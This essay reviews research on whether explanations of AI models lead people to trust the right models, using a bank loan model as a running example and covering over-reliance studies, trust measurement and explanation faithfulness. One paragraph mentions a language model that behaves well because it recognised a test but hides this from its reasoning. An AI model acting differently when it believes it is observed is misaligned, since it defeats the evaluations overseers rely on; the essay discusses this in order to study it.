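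Most tasks have no comparable option for language models. Young describes a partial solution by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a computer program and the program is then run to get the answer. Because the program produces the answer, anyone can check the steps. This works for arithmetic or logic, but not for a task like writing a sympathetic letter to one of the bank's borrowers, which can't be translated into a program.

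### When an explanation adds evidence

If the bank knows what it is worried about and can change that one thing in an application, it should run the paired check, an experiment that doesn't require an explanation of the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A full investigation of one behaviour costs about $1 to $2. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the results of experiments like this one. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools that read the tested model's internal activity than with the conversation alone.

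Explanations are more useful when nobody knows what to test. For example, tests on the bank's old records would not expose a loan model that relied on calls from the debt-collection department. But if an explanation listed "latest contact with the bank" as the main reason for most decisions, a loan officer who knew what that entry contained would see the problem. The explanation might be wrong, but the bank could check it by deleting the entry and measuring the model's accuracy again.

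Tools that examine a model's internals may also be needed where no clean experiment exists. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a language model that behaves well because it has recognised a test but doesn't mention this in its reasoning. A tester can't simply remove the recognition and run the test again, so evidence from inside the model might be the only evidence available. But nobody can check whether the tool is right in such cases. The tool failed to help on questions with known answers, which is a reason to be cautious, although similar tools have helped to find unusual behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

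The bank can make explanations more useful by asking for ones that could turn out to be false, as Longo and colleagues recommend. For example, the bank can test in seconds whether "with two fewer late payments, the model would have approved this applicant." The explanation "poor overall credit profile" might sound just as reasonable, but it makes no prediction that a test could contradict.

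## Do better explanations lead people to trust the right models?

The bank's loan officers see explanations of the model's recommendations even if those explanations are not faithful, meaning that they do not describe what produced the output. Many researchers expect explanations to make people trust a model more. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, quote a dozen papers that make this connection, then cite experiments in which explanations had no effect on trust or lowered it. They suggest three reasons: people may already trust the system fully, they may not understand the explanation, or the explanation may reveal a fault.

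More trust is an improvement only when the model is trustworthy. A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust by revealing the model's faults. For example, officers who learn that the loan model relies on calls from the debt-collection department should trust it less.

### A meta-analysis of 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194 and a slightly narrower interval.) This correlation is weak by the paper's own scale, and differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the differences in trust (0.196²).

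The studies' results also differed, and chance explains only about a fifth of the variation between them (I² = 78%). The interval of 0.174 to 0.218 is for the average correlation across studies. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to what explanations will do for a particular system.

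Some of the paper's methods are unclear. It excluded qualitative and mixed studies that reported no statistics, yet 30 of its 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 presumably reported some statistics too, but interviews and questionnaires may measure quite different things.

The other 60 studies used surveys and questionnaires. When people rate both how understandable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may give it high marks for both, so the ratings can correlate even if explanations have no effect. More importantly, the correlation would be just as high if the explanations had led people to trust bad models, because it doesn't depend on whether the systems deserved trust.

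### How to tell whether trust is well placed

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, complains that most studies ask people to rate their trust in a model and treat a higher rating as a success, usually without knowing whether those people should trust it. The aim should be to avoid both errors in this table:

| | Trustworthy model | Untrustworthy model |
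|---|---|---|
| **Person trusts it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **Person distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

Trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness caused it, and the table alone doesn't show whether it did. Miller, like Jacovi and colleagues, therefore wants researchers to vary the model's quality and see whether trust changes with it.

The bank could do this with two versions of its loan model, one of them deliberately made worse by adding random errors. Each officer works with one version, and gets no explanations, explanations of type A or explanations of type B. The bank then counts how often the officers choose to rely on the model. Suppose these are the results:

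| | Rely on the good version | Rely on the bad version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Explanations A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Explanations B | 82% | 50% | 32 points |

B is clearly the better choice, even though it lowered average reliance from 75% to 66%, because reliance fell only for the bad version and rose slightly for the good one. A raised reliance by ten points for both versions, and officers with A were no better at telling the versions apart than officers with no explanations. A study that measured only average trust would recommend A because it raised the average.

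Miller adds that participants need a real choice about whether to rely on the model. They also need something to lose, such as a bonus for good decisions, because trust involves accepting a risk. In the designs Miller recommends, people get to know one or two models and then decide, before seeing the model's answer, whether to hand over a task. This measures trust in the model more directly than asking people whether they agree with an answer, since they might have reached the same answer without help.

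### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Most experiments show people a model's answer and count how often they accept it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as the share of a model's wrong predictions that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct prediction. People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones.

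Suppose the loan officers make 100 decisions with a model that is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Right decisions | 70 | 77 |

Since each decision is a yes or a no, rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision. The explanations led to 12 more right decisions and lost five, but the officers became worse at distinguishing good advice from bad. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations fell from 25 points to 15. Their accuracy rose only because they followed the model more often, so the rise isn't evidence that explanations helped them judge the model. They would have made 80 right decisions by accepting every recommendation.

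With a worse model, the same change in behaviour would do harm. If the model were right half the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanations would lower the officers' accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%.

Combining the two acceptance rates into one score can hide over-reliance. Miller describes a measure by Schmidt and Biessmann that divides the information a person's answers give about the model's answers by the information they give about the correct ones. A score of 1 is supposed to mean "perfectly calibrated trust". Suppose an officer accepts 70 of 80 correct recommendations and 10 of 20 wrong ones, with the mistakes spread evenly between approvals and refusals. The officer agrees with the model 80 times and is right 80 times, so the score is 1, even though they accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

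### When people and the model are equally good

Many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in these studies the model alone did better than people working with it. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%. Anything that made people defer to the more accurate model would have raised their score.

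Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the model was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for the model's answer.

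On all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. Even explanations chosen by a human expert didn't help significantly.

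Although there was no overall effect, explaining only the recommended answer for the beer reviews and law school questions made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, the explanations instead improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on book reviews for themselves, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

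Another version added the case for the other answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubt a recommendation still need to be able to work out the right answer themselves.

### When people can see how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model that people can read directly gives better results. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some people saw its formula and others saw only its result. Both versions predicted the same price for almost every flat, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

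People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's results. On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the effect may appear only in extreme cases.

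Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they gave some participants a note saying the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment that asked for their own estimate before they knew about the model.

If a bank replaces its loan model with a short decision tree, its officers may not catch more mistakes. An officer with 40 applications to process might follow the tree's questions one by one and not notice that an applicant's income has an extra zero.

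### When the explanation makes checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues produced the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

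The path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right, up") didn't help, because it was also hard to follow. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw that version.

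Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against benefit. People can accept an answer without effort or spend effort checking it. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. Consistent with people weighing effort against benefit, they accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

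The account also predicts that people will check good models less. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a recommendation, and the model is wrong once in 50. The officer needs more than eight hours to find one mistake. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, finding a mistake takes 50 minutes, which the bank might consider worthwhile. If the model is wrong once in 1,000, finding a mistake takes almost 17 hours, even with one-minute checks.

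But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a path that does so proves the answer right. A list of the main reasons for declining a loan cannot prove that the decision was right, because an applicant with a high debt ratio may still repay. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation, whereas explanations of real models often look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

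### Answers from language models

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, even when people don't ask for them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers to eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers call the supporting details an explanation, but they don't assume that these details describe how the model reached its answer.

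| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When people saw only the model's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the study used questions that most people get wrong.

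The best format depends on the model's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Explanations would then look better than sources because, as in the loan example, they make people follow a model that is usually right.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, the first roughly half the second. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can help readers catch a mistake if they can spot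 the flaw without knowing the subject.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people spot flaws in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one moral judgement about a scenario with a picture, together with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had planted errors in most of the texts:

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
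|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice. The 39.4% figure overstates how well readers detected errors, because 15.5% of readers also reported errors when the reasoning was sound. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but didn't significantly change their trust or their agreement with the verdict.

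People's trust in the model correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with its verdict. Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust a model for reaching the verdict they favour, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. "Regardless" is too strong, since contradictions and invented details lowered average trust by about a point. People may also have rejected some verdicts because they found flaws in the reasoning, which would explain part of the correlation. Every participant had to say whether the reasoning contained an error before rating their trust. Ordinary users aren't asked this, so they might notice even fewer errors.

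### Evidence within reach

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance when people could easily read the evidence. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of a small language model that was right about half of them. Participants could use the model's verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence figure. All three groups could open the two documents the model had used.

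| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. In every group, people used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, distinguishes between how understandable an explanation seems to people and whether it helps them achieve their goal. In this experiment, people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but the explanations had no measurable effect on which verdicts they used.

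The explanations may still have had a downside. People in the group without reasons were more likely to open every document (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups), so people who were given reasons seem to have partly relied on them instead of reading the evidence. This matters little if the reasons summarise the evidence well, but if they don't, people who skip the documents lose their best chance of noticing the problem.

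The low rate of over-reliance in the fact-checking study isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' results. Participants in the fact-checking study could ask for more research if they were doubtful, whereas Kim and colleagues made people answer yes or no to questions chosen to mislead them. The evidence was also easier to reach in the fact-checking study, where almost everyone opened at least one document. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source.

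Sources help only if they are good and people use them. Kim and colleagues gave people real, mostly accurate sources. When the model was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but ignored them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. A loan model that attached an impressive but irrelevant document to every recommendation could increase trust in the same way.

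### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps depends largely on how much effort it saves in checking the answer. The highlighted path made a large maze far easier to check. A paragraph about Brazil's population supports the answer, but a reader who doesn't know the true figures still has to look them up. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

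Effort can't be the only cause of over-reliance. If it were, useless explanations would make no difference, but some explanations made over-reliance worse. People may treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. Participants told Kim and colleagues that a bare answer felt incomplete or was hard to trust, and 28 of them said they had gone against the model when it gave no explanation. If people take a lack of reasons as a warning, always giving reasons removes that warning without making the model more accurate.

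An explanation may also distract people from something more important, as the formula did for the flat with three bathrooms. At the bank, a loan officer might overlook something that only they know, such as that the applicant's employer is about to close. The title of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge (2025)* describes this problem.

The bank could make its officers decide before they see the recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of interventions that force people to think for themselves, such as making them wait for the explanation. These interventions reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted less of the correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a bank that asked its officers which design they trusted most might pick the wrong one.

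On balance, the experiments support only a narrow version of the claim that explanations help people to trust the right models: an explanation helps when it lets the reader spot a mistake with much less work than finding it unaided. For the loan model, "the applicant's stated income is $4,000,000 a month" would meet this condition, because an officer can see at once that someone mistyped the figure, but "poor overall credit profile" would not.

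Most of these studies used paid participants on short tasks with small rewards, and often gave them no feedback. A loan officer who works with the same model for a year will learn some of its weaknesses, with or without explanations. The language models in these studies were also much weaker than current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people have less reason to check, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

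### Should developers aim for trustworthiness first?

Kästner and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize making a system trustworthy over making it trusted. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer-detection system could therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it.

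By this definition, explanations can make a system more trustworthy, because they can justify someone's belief that it works. The argument for priority doesn't depend on counting people's evidence as part of trustworthiness. It rests on three reasons:

- **Control.** Developers can influence how well a system works much more than they can influence trust, which also depends on people's attitudes, past experiences and friends.
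- **Harm.** If a system is untrustworthy, people will either stop trusting it eventually or go on trusting it by mistake, which can be disastrous.
- **Durability.** Trust in a bad system is likely to collapse when it fails, whereas a good system can earn more trust as people use it.

The first reason is the weakest. Marketing and a polished interface can raise trust quickly, while fixing a discriminatory model may take months. Because developers can manipulate trust so easily, they have another reason not to make it their main goal.

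A trustworthy system can fail to do any good if people don't trust it enough to use it. Kästner and colleagues call this failed trust, and give the example of an elderly person who ignores a reliable navigation system. They say developers should ideally want both trustworthiness and trust, but they also argue that a trustworthy system in a court is less likely to do wrong than an untrustworthy one, whether or not people trust it. This is true if the system decides cases itself or judges have to follow it, but not if judges are free to ignore its advice and always do, because then its quality has no effect.

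Disuse can also do harm. Suppose loan officers judge 850 of 1,000 applicants correctly, while a new model, which also treats ethnic groups equally, judges 950 correctly. If the officers ignore the model, the bank makes 100 more mistakes than it would have made with the model, and many of the people affected are applicants who would have repaid.

So the bank also has to work on trust, but only after it has a good model. It can then let the officers practise on old applications, tell them after each one whether the model was right, and show them which kinds of applicant the model handles badly. This should raise their trust if the model is good and lower it if the model is bad, so it is a safer way to encourage use than an explanation designed to persuade.
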